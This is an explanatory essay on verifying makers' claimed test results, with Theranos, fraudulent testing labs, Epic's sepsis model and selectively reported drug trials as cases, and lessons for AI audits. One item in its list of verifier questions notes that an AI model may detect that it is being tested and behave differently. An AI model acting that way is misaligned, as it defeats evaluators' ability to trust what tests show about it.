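# Verifying Claimed Test Results for High-Stakes Products, and What It Means for AI

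## Claims, tests and the people who check them

Makers of medical devices, cars, building materials and AI systems usually test their products before selling them and tell buyers and regulators what the tests found. For example, a carmaker publishes an emissions figure, an insulation maker reports how its boards behaved in a fire test, and an AI company states that its newest model refuses to help with weapons. Most people who rely on these claims did not see the tests and could not repeat them. Verification means checking whether such a claim is true, using evidence that does not rest only on the maker's word.

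Checking claimed test results is an old practice for many products, with its own laboratories, laws and professional bodies, but it is new for AI. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains do. Most of the vocabulary also comes from the older fields.

### The vocabulary, applied to a blood analyser

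Suppose a company sells a desktop analyser that measures glucose in a drop of blood, and states that its readings fall within 10 per cent of a hospital laboratory's. (The American company Theranos built a business on false statements about such a machine.) The company's statement is a claim, which *Software Assurance Using Structured Assurance Case Models* defines as a statement about some property that people can evaluate for truth and support with objective evidence. Much advertising does not meet this definition, including slogans such as "The analyser doctors love".

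ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines a test as determining one or more characteristics of a thing according to a procedure. To test its analyser, the company might split each of 200 blood samples in two, run one half on the analyser and the other on a reference instrument, and compare the readings. The 400 readings are the raw data. The figure in the brochure, say an average difference of 4 per cent, is a result someone computed from them.

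Evaluation is broader than verification. It covers any testing of a product's properties, whether or not the maker claimed anything about them, so a researcher who checks how the analyser handles blood from anaemic patients is evaluating it even if the company never mentioned anaemia. Verification starts from a claim. ISO uses the word for claims about events that have already occurred and results already obtained, and uses "validation" for checking whether a claim about future use is plausible. An outsider can therefore verify that 200 samples gave the reported readings and still not know how the analyser will perform in a hot ambulance.

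An inspector examines the object and judges whether it meets requirements, for instance by opening the casing to see whether the parts match the drawings. An auditor systematically examines a product, a record or an organisation against requirements set beforehand. The analyser company's auditor might go through calibration logs, staff training records and raw data without running a blood sample on the machine.

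ISO classifies checks by who does them. First-party checks are done by the maker, or by an outside consultant who acts for the maker and under its control. Second-party checks are done by someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a hospital that is thinking of buying it. ISO also puts consumer organisations and regulators in this group, though readers may think of regulators as independent. A third party is independent of the maker and has no user interest in the product. Independence here means freedom from the maker's control or authority, and the definition does not bar the maker from choosing and paying the laboratory.

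A written statement that a product, process or organisation meets a stated standard is called a declaration if the maker issues it and a certification if a third party does. Accreditation is an accreditation body's formal recognition that a laboratory, certifier or auditor is competent to do its work. ISO advises customers to look for accreditation but says it is not compulsory. A certificate does not in itself give the buyer any legal guarantee.

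Tests and checks are meant to provide assurance, meaning justified confidence in a claim. Assurance comes in degrees. A hospital has very little assurance about a diagnostic machine if it has only read the brochure, and a good deal more if it has run its own patients' samples through the machine. For AI audits, Brundage and colleagues propose a four-step scale of AI Assurance Levels.

### Accuracy, safety and the rule of three

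Accuracy is the easiest property to verify, because anyone with the right equipment can repeat the test. If a blood analyser is off by 20 per cent on average, a second laboratory will detect the error within a few dozen samples. The difficulty is choosing the samples, because an analyser can be accurate for healthy adults and inaccurate for newborns. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless the reader knows whose blood was tested.

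A safety claim concerns rare failures across many conditions, so checking it by repeating tests becomes expensive. If the analyser gave a dangerously wrong reading once in every 100,000 uses, a comparison on 200 samples would miss the fault about 998 times in 1,000. The company could then truthfully report that it had seen no dangerous readings.

After *n* independent trials without a dangerous failure, the upper 95 per cent confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. To derive this, let *p* be the chance of a dangerous failure on any one trial, so that the chance of *n* clean trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, a clean run counts against a value of *p* if that value would have given the run less than a 5 per cent chance. The bound is therefore the value of *p* at which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*,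 so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, trace it to papers from 1981 and 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) brought it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, when keyhole surgery was booming and surgeons were claiming series of operations with no deaths, or even no complications. They recommend the formula for more than 30 cases. At exactly 30 it gives 10 per cent, while the full calculation gives 9.5. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* gives the example of a hospital that moves low-risk heart patients to ordinary beds without monitors and sees no cardiac arrest among the first 100. By the rule, the true risk could still be as high as 3 per cent, or one patient in 33. Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005) explain that after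 no events among *n* patients, three events among the next *n* would be quite possible.

To support a claim of "fewer than 1 dangerous reading in 100,000", the analyser company needs about 300,000 trials without a dangerous reading. One machine testing 200 samples a day would take more than four years to run them. A single failure would raise the multiplier from 3 to about 4.7, so the company would need about 474,000 trials in total, with no second failure, to make the same claim.

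Even 300,000 clean trials support it only under certain assumptions:

- The trials are independent. Blood from 50 donors, run 6,000 times each, carries far less information than the total suggests, and so do test strips that all come from one production batch.
- They resemble real use. A failure that appears only in heat, or on a low battery, will not turn up on a laboratory bench.
- Someone knows the right answer each time, since otherwise a wrong reading passes as a clean trial.
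- The product stays the same throughout.
- The company counts every trial. If it restarts the count after each failure and publishes only the last, clean run, it can get a much worse machine through.

The "95 per cent" describes the method. A machine whose true failure rate is above the bound would produce such a clean run less than one time in twenty. This does not mean that this particular machine has a 95 per cent chance of being below the bound, because that chance also depends on what people knew before the trials, a subject Winkler and colleagues take up. An analyser that closely copies a design that has performed well for ten years deserves more confidence after the same clean run than an entirely new one.

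Even a very low failure rate matters for AI because models receive so many requests. An AI model that answers a million test requests without a dangerous reply might still have a failure rate of 3 in a million, which would mean 3,000 dangerous replies over a billion requests from the public. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each query would produce the unwanted behaviour, instead of recording only whether it did. The largest of these probabilities grew predictably as the number of queries rose, so they could extend the trend beyond what they had tested. They predicted the emergence of behaviours such as help with dangerous chemical synthesis at up to a thousand times the query volume of the test. This method gets more information from each trial than the rule of three does, but it also assumes that the trend continues.

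### Why security claims are different

Suppose the company also says that nobody can alter the analyser's readings over the hospital's network. No number of clean trials can put a limit on this risk, because attackers don't pick inputs at random. They search for one that works, and can then use it every time.

Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that a successful attack shows a system is insecure, but no observation can show that a system is secure, because one with no known flaws may have flaws that nobody has found yet. Herley gives the example of a password of six lowercase letters that protected an account at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident. That record doesn't show whether the password was safe. Herley spends much of the paper criticizing security advice that treats every precaution as indispensable when no evidence could ever show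 that one is unnecessary.

There are two partial solutions. The maker can set specific goals, such as encrypted connections and signed software updates, and a tester can check whether the analyser meets them. But meeting them doesn't prove that the analyser is secure, because an attacker may think of something the goals don't cover. Alternatively, mathematicians can prove that some class of attack is impossible. Such proofs are valuable, but they depend on assumptions about what an attacker can do, and the guarantee doesn't hold if any of those assumptions is wrong.

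An outsider can therefore verify only a narrower claim than "secure", for example that a team of known skill, with known access, attacked the analyser for six weeks and did not get in. That is evidence of security, though it becomes weaker as attackers learn. For an AI model, the same claim can be about safety or security, depending on the user. "It will not explain how to make a nerve agent" is a safety claim when the users are ordinary people and a security claim when someone is trying to defeat the safeguards. A low failure rate with ordinary users gives a buyer little evidence of how often deliberate attacks would succeed.

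### Three regimes for letting a product onto the market

The law determines how much checking must happen before a sale. Aboy and Minssen note in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing* that most developed countries regulate medical devices much as the United States or the European Union does, so those two systems can represent the rest. Together they contain three regimes.

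In the lightest form of checking, the maker declares its own product compliant. No central EU body grants permission to use the CE mark found on toys, drones and medical appliances, according to *CE marking*, the European Union's official guide for businesses. The European Commission explains that the manufacturer carries out the assessment, compiles the technical file, signs the declaration and applies the mark. National authorities may check afterwards and demand the file, which the manufacturer must keep for at least ten years. The mark refers only to the product's compliance when it went on the market.

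For many riskier products, EU law requires a notified body, a private organisation that an EU country has designated to assess products before sale. The body's four-digit number then appears beside the CE letters, so a buyer who knows this can tell whether a notified body was involved. The European Commission calls the work "a service to manufacturers in an area of public interest", which implies some tension between serving manufacturers and serving the public.

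Blood analysers fall under both regimes. EU rules sort diagnostic products into classes from A, the lowest risk, to D. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Classification Rules for in vitro Diagnostic Medical Devices* (2023) places home glucose meters, their strips and blood glucose tests for managing diabetes in class C, which requires assessment by a notified body. Laboratory instruments belong to class A, according to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2020-16*, and BSI, itself a notified body, confirms that makers of non-sterile class A devices declare conformity themselves. A hospital can therefore use test kits that a notified body has assessed in an analyser that only its maker has declared compliant. Only class D products, which include tests that screen donated blood for dangerous infections, undergo routine performance checks by an official EU reference laboratory.

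Even this is much stricter than the previous EU directive, under which only about 8 per cent of diagnostic devices needed a notified body's certificate, according to EUbusiness. But in December 2025 the Commission proposed looser classification for certain devices and an end to fixed five-year recertification. Trevino, in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, described the package as still open to change in September 2026.

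The third regime is approval by a government agency, such as the US Food and Drug Administration. The FDA generally requires its own approval for the riskiest devices, class III, which include mechanical heart valves. A class II device usually needs only "clearance", for which the maker must show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. Makers of most class I devices, such as tongue depressors, don't have to notify the agency before sale. A company that has only registered its factory with the FDA has no approval of any kind, even if its website implies otherwise.

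State agencies seldom run the tests again. The FDA reviews results from tests that companies carried out and "does not develop or test products itself", apart from batch testing of certain biological products. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), the FDA agrees the test protocol with the developer in advance, can inspect a company's data, processes and systems at will, and leaves the burden of proof with the company. In all three regimes, the maker produces most of the evidence, but the regimes differ in how closely anyone else examines it.

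Most claims by AI developers are checked under something close to the lightest regime. Brundage and colleagues found that outside assessors rely largely on public information and public products, and that when a company gives them more access, it can influence the timing, scope and publication of their work. The Ada Lovelace Institute judged foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind products like ChatGPT, to be at least as complex as class III medical devices and more novel, and recommended requiring approval before sale.

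### What a verifier has to find out

None of these regimes guarantees that a given claim is true. Someone who wants to know whether the analyser reads within 10 per cent has to answer eight questions, and a bad answer to one can undermine good answers to the others.

1. Are the results real? The readings have to come from this analyser and from actual blood, and not from a spreadsheet or another manufacturer's machine.
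2. Did the company report all of them? Three good studies look different once a reader learns that there were ten.
3. Was the tested product the one on sale? The company may have tested a hand-built prototype, or changed the software since. AI systems change so often that, in the view of Brundage and colleagues, an audit's accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.
4. Did it behave normally under test? Any product that runs on software could in principle detect test conditions and respond to them, and an AI model may be able to tell that it is being tested.
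5. Is the checker independent of the maker, in money as well as on paper?
6. Could the checker see enough? A laboratory that receives one finished machine can measure its accuracy. It cannot learn from that machine how many earlier units failed, for which it would need the company's records.
7. What does the certificate cover? A certificate for the factory's management system does not show that the analyser is accurate. The EU's guide to CE marking also warns of "voluntary certificates", which have no legal standing and which some organisations issue without testing the product at all.
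8. Does anyone act on the findings? If a laboratory discovers that the analyser misreads newborns' blood, and nobody has both the duty and the power to stop its sale, hospitals will go on using it.

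## Fabricated or wrong results, and independent retesting

A reported test result can be false because someone invented it or measured badly. Both harm patients, but fabrication is harder to detect. An honest mistake usually leaves traces in the maker's files, while someone who invents a result can also invent the files.

### Ways to catch a false result

The easiest check is to read the raw data. A reviewer who obtains all 400 readings behind the blood analyser's brochure can recompute the average difference and see whether it comes to 4 per cent. They can also look for readings that the instrument cannot display, tests dated before the samples arrived, and less scatter than real blood would produce. These checks work well against carelessness, but they work against a careful forger only if the files come straight from the instrument, since anyone can type plausible numbers into a spreadsheet.

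Copied data is easier to catch, as long as someone has both copies. Suppose a laboratory weighs ten guinea pigs to the nearest gram, and such animals' weights are spread evenly over a range of 50 grams. The chance that ten animals in a different study have the same weights in the same order is 1 in 50¹⁰, or roughly 1 in 100 million billion, so one such match is practically proof of copying. But a device maker will probably never notice it, because the other study is in another company's application and usually only the regulator has both.

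A reviewer who can get actual samples has better options, such as splitting each sample and sending the halves to two laboratories. Both halves come from the same donor, so a large disagreement must come from the laboratories or from something that happened to a tube on the way. To find out which laboratory is wrong, the reviewer needs a reference method of known accuracy.

In proficiency testing, an outside body sends samples to many laboratories without telling them the right answers, then grades their results. US rules require it for many blood tests. The pass mark is 80 per cent, so a laboratory that receives five samples may get one wrong. The laboratory usually knows which samples are from the test, so it can give them to its best technician or run them on a different machine. Samples sent under an invented patient's name avoid this problem.

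The most direct check is to buy the product or service and test it again on new samples. This does not depend on the maker's honesty, and a maker who doesn't know about the test cannot prepare for it.

### Theranos

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003. Investors came to value it at $9 billion, mainly because of the Edison, a machine that was supposed to run tests on a few drops of blood from a pricked finger. *Regulation Versus Overregulation of LDTs* (Del Rio and Perez, 2016) reports that Theranos refused to disclose its methods, so other scientists had almost no published data to examine and very few comparisons with established laboratories.

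The company could do this because of a gap in US oversight. Theranos ran patients' blood on the Edison in its own laboratory, so its tests counted as laboratory-developed tests, which a single laboratory designs, makes and uses. Selling the machine to hospitals would typically have required clearance or approval from the FDA. In 1996 the FDA had announced that it believed it had authority over laboratory-developed tests but would not exercise it. That left oversight to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that certifies clinical laboratories. As Del Rio and Perez explain, a laboratory must establish the accuracy of its own tests, but outsiders review that work only when they survey the laboratory, typically every two years. The laboratory can report results to patients before that review.

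Del Rio and Perez nevertheless oppose FDA review of these tests. They would rather strengthen the law CMS works under, and they point out that laboratories offered HIV tests several years before approved kits reached the market. That argument is good for a new disease but much weaker for sodium or cholesterol, which other laboratories could already measure well. The FDA issued a rule in 2024 to bring laboratory-developed tests under its review, but a federal court in Texas struck it down in March 2025.

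Inspectors visited Theranos before the scandal. According to a lecture from LSU Health Sciences Center, they asked for data showing that the company had fully validated three instruments in its Arizona laboratory. Theranos said it had done this in California before shipping them, but it had no data to show. It then validated them again and supplied the data, and the inspectors accepted the correction. They were right to ask for validation data, but the request did not cover Theranos's proprietary devices. Fortune (2016) reported that these were in Newark, California, and that the Arizona laboratory used only conventional equipment from outside suppliers. Similarly, John Carreyrou, whose Wall Street Journal articles exposed the company, writes in *Bad Blood* (2018) that a state inspector who came in 2013 toured a room of commercial analysers but never saw the room downstairs where Theranos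 kept its own devices, the Edisons.

CMS inspected the Newark laboratory in the autumn of 2015, and this time the inspectors read the quality-control records. Laboratories check a machine by running control material, a fluid whose correct reading they know. If they accept anything within two standard deviations of that value, as many do, a machine that works properly will fail about 5 per cent of checks by chance. In October 2014, 29 per cent of the checks on Theranos's own devices fell outside the range the company had set, and it kept using the machines. Some tests failed far more often, and MD+DI (2016) reported a failure rate of 87 per cent for a hormone that affects testosterone levels.

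The laboratory also had trouble with ordinary equipment. Westgard (2016), in *Another thing about Theranos*, quotes the inspectors on a Siemens machine that measured blood clotting. On one day in September 2015, staff ran the same control twelve times without getting an acceptable value. Over the preceding months, the control had read too low on 32 of 69 days, and on 23 of those days staff had not rerun it.

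In a March 2016 letter, CMS (2016) rejected Theranos's plan to correct these problems. The company had supplied data showing that it ran controls on the Edison before May 2014, but it could not produce any procedure from that time for deciding how many to run or what counted as a pass. It also submitted a log sheet as evidence of improvement. The sheet recorded a quality test on a batch of culture medium on 14 January 2016, but listed the batch as arriving on 18 January. A supervisor had reviewed the sheet without noting the discrepancy.

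### The Mount Sinai comparison

Meanwhile, Kidd, Hoffman and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai had independently tested Theranos's service for *Evaluation of direct-to-consumer low-volume lab tests in healthy adults*. They recruited 60 people in Phoenix, Arizona, in July 2015, and each person gave blood four times within six and a half hours. The first and last draws came from a vein, and the researchers divided each into six tubes for two large competitors, LabCorp and Quest. Between those draws, each person had a finger pricked at two different Theranos outlets. This produced 14 samples per person, and the researchers ordered 22 measurements on each sample. MD+DI reported that none of the companies knew about the study.

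The design is good because it separates several causes of disagreement. Sending more than one tube from the same draw to one company shows how much that company's results vary for the same blood. Blood also changes during the day as people eat and move about, and the venous draws before and after the finger pricks show by how much.

Theranos reported 12.2 per cent of its results as outside the normal range, compared with 8.3 per cent for LabCorp and 7.5 per cent for Quest, according to Fierce Biotech's *CMS report adds more pressure on embattled Theranos*. For 15 of the 22 measurements, the companies' results differed by more than chance would explain. Theranos's cholesterol readings averaged 9 per cent lower than its competitors'. Joel Dudley, one of the researchers, said in a press release quoted in The Scientist's *Inaccurate Cholesterol Tests from Theranos* that most of the variation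 was within clinically accepted limits, but that in several cases a wrong result would have led to a wrong medical decision.

These numbers are less damning than the inspection report. The study had no independent source of correct values, so it showed only that Theranos disagreed with two established laboratories. Its subjects were healthy, so it provided little evidence about readings in sick people. It also tested Theranos's service, regardless of which machine ran the tests. Theranos's validation files describe its cholesterol test as a modified version of a Siemens test, so the study's best-known finding, on cholesterol, probably wasn't about the Edison.

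### The expert report

The fullest judgement on accuracy came from Stephen Master, a laboratory physician hired as an expert by the federal prosecutors who later won Holmes's conviction for defrauding investors. Master (2021), in *Supplement to Expert Report of Stephen Master, MD, PhD, FCAP, FAACC*, used Theranos's own validation reports and quality-control records and did not need to see a machine.

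Master's method uses three numbers for each test. The bias is the average amount by which it reads too high or too low. The coefficient of variation, or CV, is the scatter of repeated readings as a percentage of their average. The total allowable error is the largest error that the laboratory will tolerate in a single reading. From these one calculates a sigma score:

sigma = (allowable error − bias) ÷ CV

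The score is the number of standard deviations between a typical reading and an unacceptable one. Specialists call a score above 4 good and a score below 2 unacceptable. Theranos's own figures gave a score of 1.00 for low levels of the pregnancy hormone hCG. If readings follow a bell curve, about one in six would miss by more than the company allowed at that score. A later version of the cartridge scored 0.54, which raises the share to about three in ten.

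Theranos also held its tests to a looser accuracy standard than recommended. Master explains that the recommended rule requires the bias plus twice the CV to stay within the allowable error, while Theranos added only one CV to the bias. A test that just meets the Theranos rule gives a reading beyond the limit about 16 per cent of the time. If it is checked on five proficiency samples with one mistake allowed, it fails with probability 1 − 0.84⁵ − 5 × 0.16 × 0.84⁴ ≈ 0.18. A laboratory with 15 such tests should therefore expect two or three to fail in each round, which matches Master's figure.

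For some tests, the problem was the finger-prick blood itself. For potassium, 6.2 per cent of the samples that were normal by an approved method read dangerously high when the blood came from a finger. For bicarbonate, the squared correlation between the finger-prick result and the approved method was 0.07, on a scale from 0 (no linear relationship) to 1 (a perfect one). Master thought that only two of the 18 tests in the report, calcium and chloride, could be acceptable for patients, and only with modifications.

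Anyone with the files can repeat the sigma calculations, because they use Theranos's numbers and a standard formula. This matters because an expert whom the prosecution pays may favour its side, and the defence asked the court to exclude the testimony. Where Master thought the company's own limit was too strict, as with testosterone, the report also gives the score under a looser limit, and that score was still poor. Kingshuk Das, who took over as Theranos's laboratory director after the inspection, had calculated similar scores for the 12 Edison tests.

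Theranos eventually voided two years of Edison results. The failed quality checks from October 2014 had been in its files for about a year before a federal inspector read them. Catching the problem required only routine science, but no one outside the company had both the right to see those records and a reason to look before patients relied on the results.

### Testing laboratories that supply false data

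Many medical device companies hire outside laboratories to do their testing. The laboratories check, for example, whether a material irritates living tissue, and the companies put the results in their applications to the FDA.

The FDA's *Fraudulent and Unreliable Laboratory Testing Data in Premarket Submissions* (February 2024) warned device makers that a growing number of testing laboratories, including many in China and India, were fabricating data or copying it from other companies' submissions. The agency conceded that a single company may find it hard to recognise copied data, but it still expected companies to notice results that were plainly impossible or inconsistent with what they knew about the device. It encouraged them to use laboratories accredited under its own scheme, but added that accreditation did not replace independently reviewing the data.

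The FDA then inspected two Chinese laboratories, Mid-Link in Tianjin and SDWH in Suzhou, and sent both warning letters in September 2024. Inspectors had found that staff failed to record and verify key research data accurately, and that neither laboratory properly identified its test animals. Without that identification, nobody can trace a reading to the animal it came from, so the raw data loses most of its value as evidence.

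In 2025 the FDA announced that it would reject all study data from both laboratories until they had addressed the problems. The FDA's *Notifications on Data Integrity* now lists a third laboratory, CCIC Huatongwei in Suzhou. The agency had repeatedly found copied, falsified or otherwise invalid data from each of the three. Rejecting everything is harsh on companies whose studies were sound, but it is hard to see an alternative, because reviewers can't trust a laboratory's other results once it has invented some.

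So a third party can itself be the source of the false data, and the company that hired it may be among the victims. Its device may even be perfectly safe. In that case an honest retest would come out well, and the invented study would never come to light unless somebody compared the files. Hiring an outside laboratory removes the maker's hand from the measurement, but someone still has to check the laboratory. (Who pays it is a separate problem, which a later section takes up.)

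### Retesting an AI model for sepsis

AI products are in one respect easier to retest than blood analysers, because a hospital with good records can compare thousands of past predictions with what happened to the patients. The best-studied case is a model from Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records. The model scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

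Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. A model that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

Hundreds of hospitals were already using the model when researchers at the University of Michigan checked the claim on their own hospital's patients. They published the result in 2021 as *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Across 38,455 hospital stays, the AUC was 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis (67 per cent), although it raised alerts for 18 per cent of all patients. About one in eight of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

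Epic disputed the study, Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. But the numbers could differ without anyone fabricating results. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. The company had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of federal health agencies and excluded scores recorded after a clinician had intervened.

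How much such choices matter became clearer when Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, scored the same model on 77,582 stays at the same hospital in three ways:

| Predictions counted | AUC |
|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Only those before any sign that doctors were treating sepsis | 0.47 |

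One of the model's inputs was whether doctors had ordered antibiotics, so part of its apparent performance may have come from doctors' existing suspicion of sepsis. The 0.87 is a correct measurement, but the relevant figure for a doctor who wants a warning is the 0.47, which is no better than guessing. An Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that organisations using the model in other workflows had published on its benefits for patients. An AUC does not measure those benefits, so it cannot confirm or refute that claim.

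Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits in four US health systems and found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86, so this time outsiders broadly confirmed its claim. False alarms remained common. With the threshold set to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, 13 to 26 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis. The study also left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises against relying on scores at that stage. At Michigan, this excluded 30 per cent of sepsis cases.

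Wong and colleagues ran the first version on the same patients, and its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 depending on the health system. If the first retest had been done where the model scored 0.84, the result would have seemed to vindicate Epic. A retest only shows how a product performs on the measure and sample used. Hospitals differ in how sick their patients are and how early doctors act, so Wong and colleagues advise each one to test the model on its own patients. Such testing is still needed, since more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

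### Error rates that only the seller has measured

It is often unclear what the advertised numbers for generative AI measure. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of patients' records. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, where a hallucination is a false or misleading statement that the software makes up. At least four major Texas hospitals had used its products by September 2024, when the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with the company.

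By the rule of three, a company could support that rate by checking about 300,000 summaries and finding no severe errors. If a clinician needed five minutes to compare each summary with the patient's chart, the checking would take 25,000 hours. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces had announced more than 5.4 million summaries, but unchecked summaries are not evidence that severe errors are rare. The rate also depends on which errors the company calls severe.

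The attorney general alleged the figure was likely inaccurate. Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believed it had stated its rate accurately. The settlement did not resolve whether the figure was accurate. It requires Pieces to disclose clearly what its metrics mean or, as Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* explains, to have an outside auditor substantiate them. Disclosure would at least let a hospital try to check the rate itself, though a definition alone is not evidence that the rate is true.

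In 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission brought a case against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98 per cent accurate. According to the Commission, independent testing on general-purpose text found an accuracy of 53 per cent, barely better than tossing a coin if half the texts are by humans. It alleged that the model had been trained to classify only academic writing, while Workado marketed the tool for much wider use. The Commission's order bars Workado from making such accuracy claims without reliable evidence, and requires it to keep that evidence. The 53 per cent figure was enough to discredit the advertisement, but a teacher could not use it to work out how often the tool wrongly flags students' own writing, because a single accuracy figure combines those errors with the AI-written essays that the tool missed.

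## Selective reporting and access to the full data

A company can mislead buyers with accurate numbers by leaving out unfavourable results. If the maker of the blood analyser runs ten studies and publishes only the three with good results, an outsider who recomputes the published averages will find them correct, but the claim based on them could still be false.

This is selective reporting, choosing what to publish based on how the results turned out. It also happens within a single study, when a company measures many things and reports only the flattering results. Checks for forged data don't detect it. The outsider needs to know what else the company tested, and the best source is a list made before the results came in.

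### Antidepressants in two sets of records

The FDA keeps such a list for medicines sold in the United States. Drug companies must register with the agency every trial they intend to use in an application for approval, say in advance how they will analyse it, and hand over the raw data afterwards. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with what journals had published about them.

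| FDA's judgement of the trial | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (38 trials) | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable (36 trials) | 11 | 3 | 22 |

A doctor who read every published article would have counted 48 of 51 trials as positive, or 94 per cent, while the FDA's figure for positive trials was 51 per cent.

The 11 articles that presented negative or questionable trials as positive did so without false data. In each trial, the drug did not clearly beat the placebo on the primary outcome, the measurement that the protocol named in advance as the test of whether the drug worked. Nine of the articles left out the primary result, two played it down, and all 11 highlighted something more favourable. Measuring more outcomes makes it easier to find a favourable one. With 20 unrelated outcomes, a drug that does nothing will still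 show a "statistically significant" difference on at least one about 64 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰).

The drugs did beat placebo overall. Their average effect size, the gap between drug and placebo divided by the spread in patients' scores, was 0.31 in the FDA's records and 0.41 in the journals, or 32 per cent higher. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had withheld the missing trials or journals had rejected them.

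A later analysis, *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy of treatments*, added 31 trials of newer drugs. Journals published 25 of the 52 trials that the FDA did not consider positive. Ten of those were reported as positive, and another five had an abstract concluding that the treatment worked. A busy reader would therefore have noticed the disappointing result in only ten of the 52 trials.

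### Study 329

Study 329 shows how much a trial's report can differ from its protocol. In the trial, which SmithKline Beecham ran in the 1990s, 275 depressed teenagers took paroxetine, an older drug (imipramine), or a placebo for eight weeks. The 2001 journal article called paroxetine effective and generally well tolerated.

Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues reanalysed the trial in *Restoring Study 329* (2015), following the original protocol and using patient records to which the company, by then GlaxoSmithKline, had given them access. Depression scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on placebo, a difference that could well be due to chance. The article's favourable findings had come from outcomes that the protocol did not specify. The reanalysis also found suicidal or self-injurious behaviour in 11 of the 93 patients on paroxetine, where the article had listed five under the heading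 "emotional lability". No team could have done this recount from the published article alone. It required judgement about how to classify what doctors wrote, so another team might reach a somewhat different number.

### The struggle for the Tamiflu reports

From the mid-2000s, governments spent billions of pounds stockpiling the influenza drugs oseltamivir (Tamiflu, made by Roche) and zanamivir. British and American pandemic plans assumed that treatment would cut hospital admissions by about half. *Multisystem failure* (Jefferson, 2014) traces this assumption to a 2003 article that pooled ten trials of Tamiflu. Roche had sponsored the trials, funded the article and employed some of its authors.

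In 2009 a reader alerted researchers at Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, that journals had published only two of the ten trials. Cochrane's 2006 review had relied on the article that pooled all ten. The researchers asked the article's authors for the data, but they did not have it and referred the researchers to Roche. According to *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports* (Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar, 2012), Roche proposed a contract that would have made all the data confidential and forbidden the researchers to reveal that the contract existed. The researchers declined to sign.

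They wanted the clinical study reports that companies write for regulators. These contain the protocol, the analysis plan and detailed results, and a report on a large trial typically runs to 2,000 or 3,000 pages (Cohen, 2013, *Roche offers researchers access to all Tamiflu trials*). In December 2009 Roche promised full reports within days, then sent about 3,200 pages covering ten trials, but none of the reports was complete. A freedom of information request to the European Medicines Agency (EMA) produced more than 20,000 further pages in 2011, and Roche released 77 full reports in 2013.

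The review that followed was Jefferson, Jones and colleagues (2014), *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children*. In adults, Tamiflu shortened the time until symptoms began to ease from 7 days to 6.3. The pooled article had reported 59 per cent fewer hospital admissions, but the full set of trials showed no significant effect. About one adult in 22 vomited because of the drug. Taking Tamiflu preventively did reduce the risk of symptomatic influenza.

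The full reports left some questions open. Admissions were so rare in the trials that the data were consistent with anything from a 43 per cent reduction to a 50 per cent increase. No trial had defined pneumonia, and releasing the data could not supply a measurement the company never made, so nobody could verify the recorded cases.

The FDA had read the full reports in 1999 and called the benefits modest. In 2000 it told Roche that promotional material claiming 45 per cent fewer secondary infections was false or misleading. The stockpiling went ahead even though the FDA, the best-informed regulator, had published its doubts on the drug's label.

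### Objections to releasing the data

Roche gave the Cochrane researchers changing reasons for refusing to share the data. It cited patient confidentiality and its intellectual property, said that regulators had already reviewed the data, and questioned the researchers' independence.

Patient privacy is the most serious of these objections, because a full report can contain individual medical histories, and a rare illness may identify a patient even without a name. Doshi and colleagues reply that companies can redact these details and that protocols and analysis plans contain no patient data. Redaction takes work, but that does not justify withholding the whole report. For the most sensitive records, a company can let researchers analyse the files on its own system without taking copies, as GlaxoSmithKline did for Study 329.

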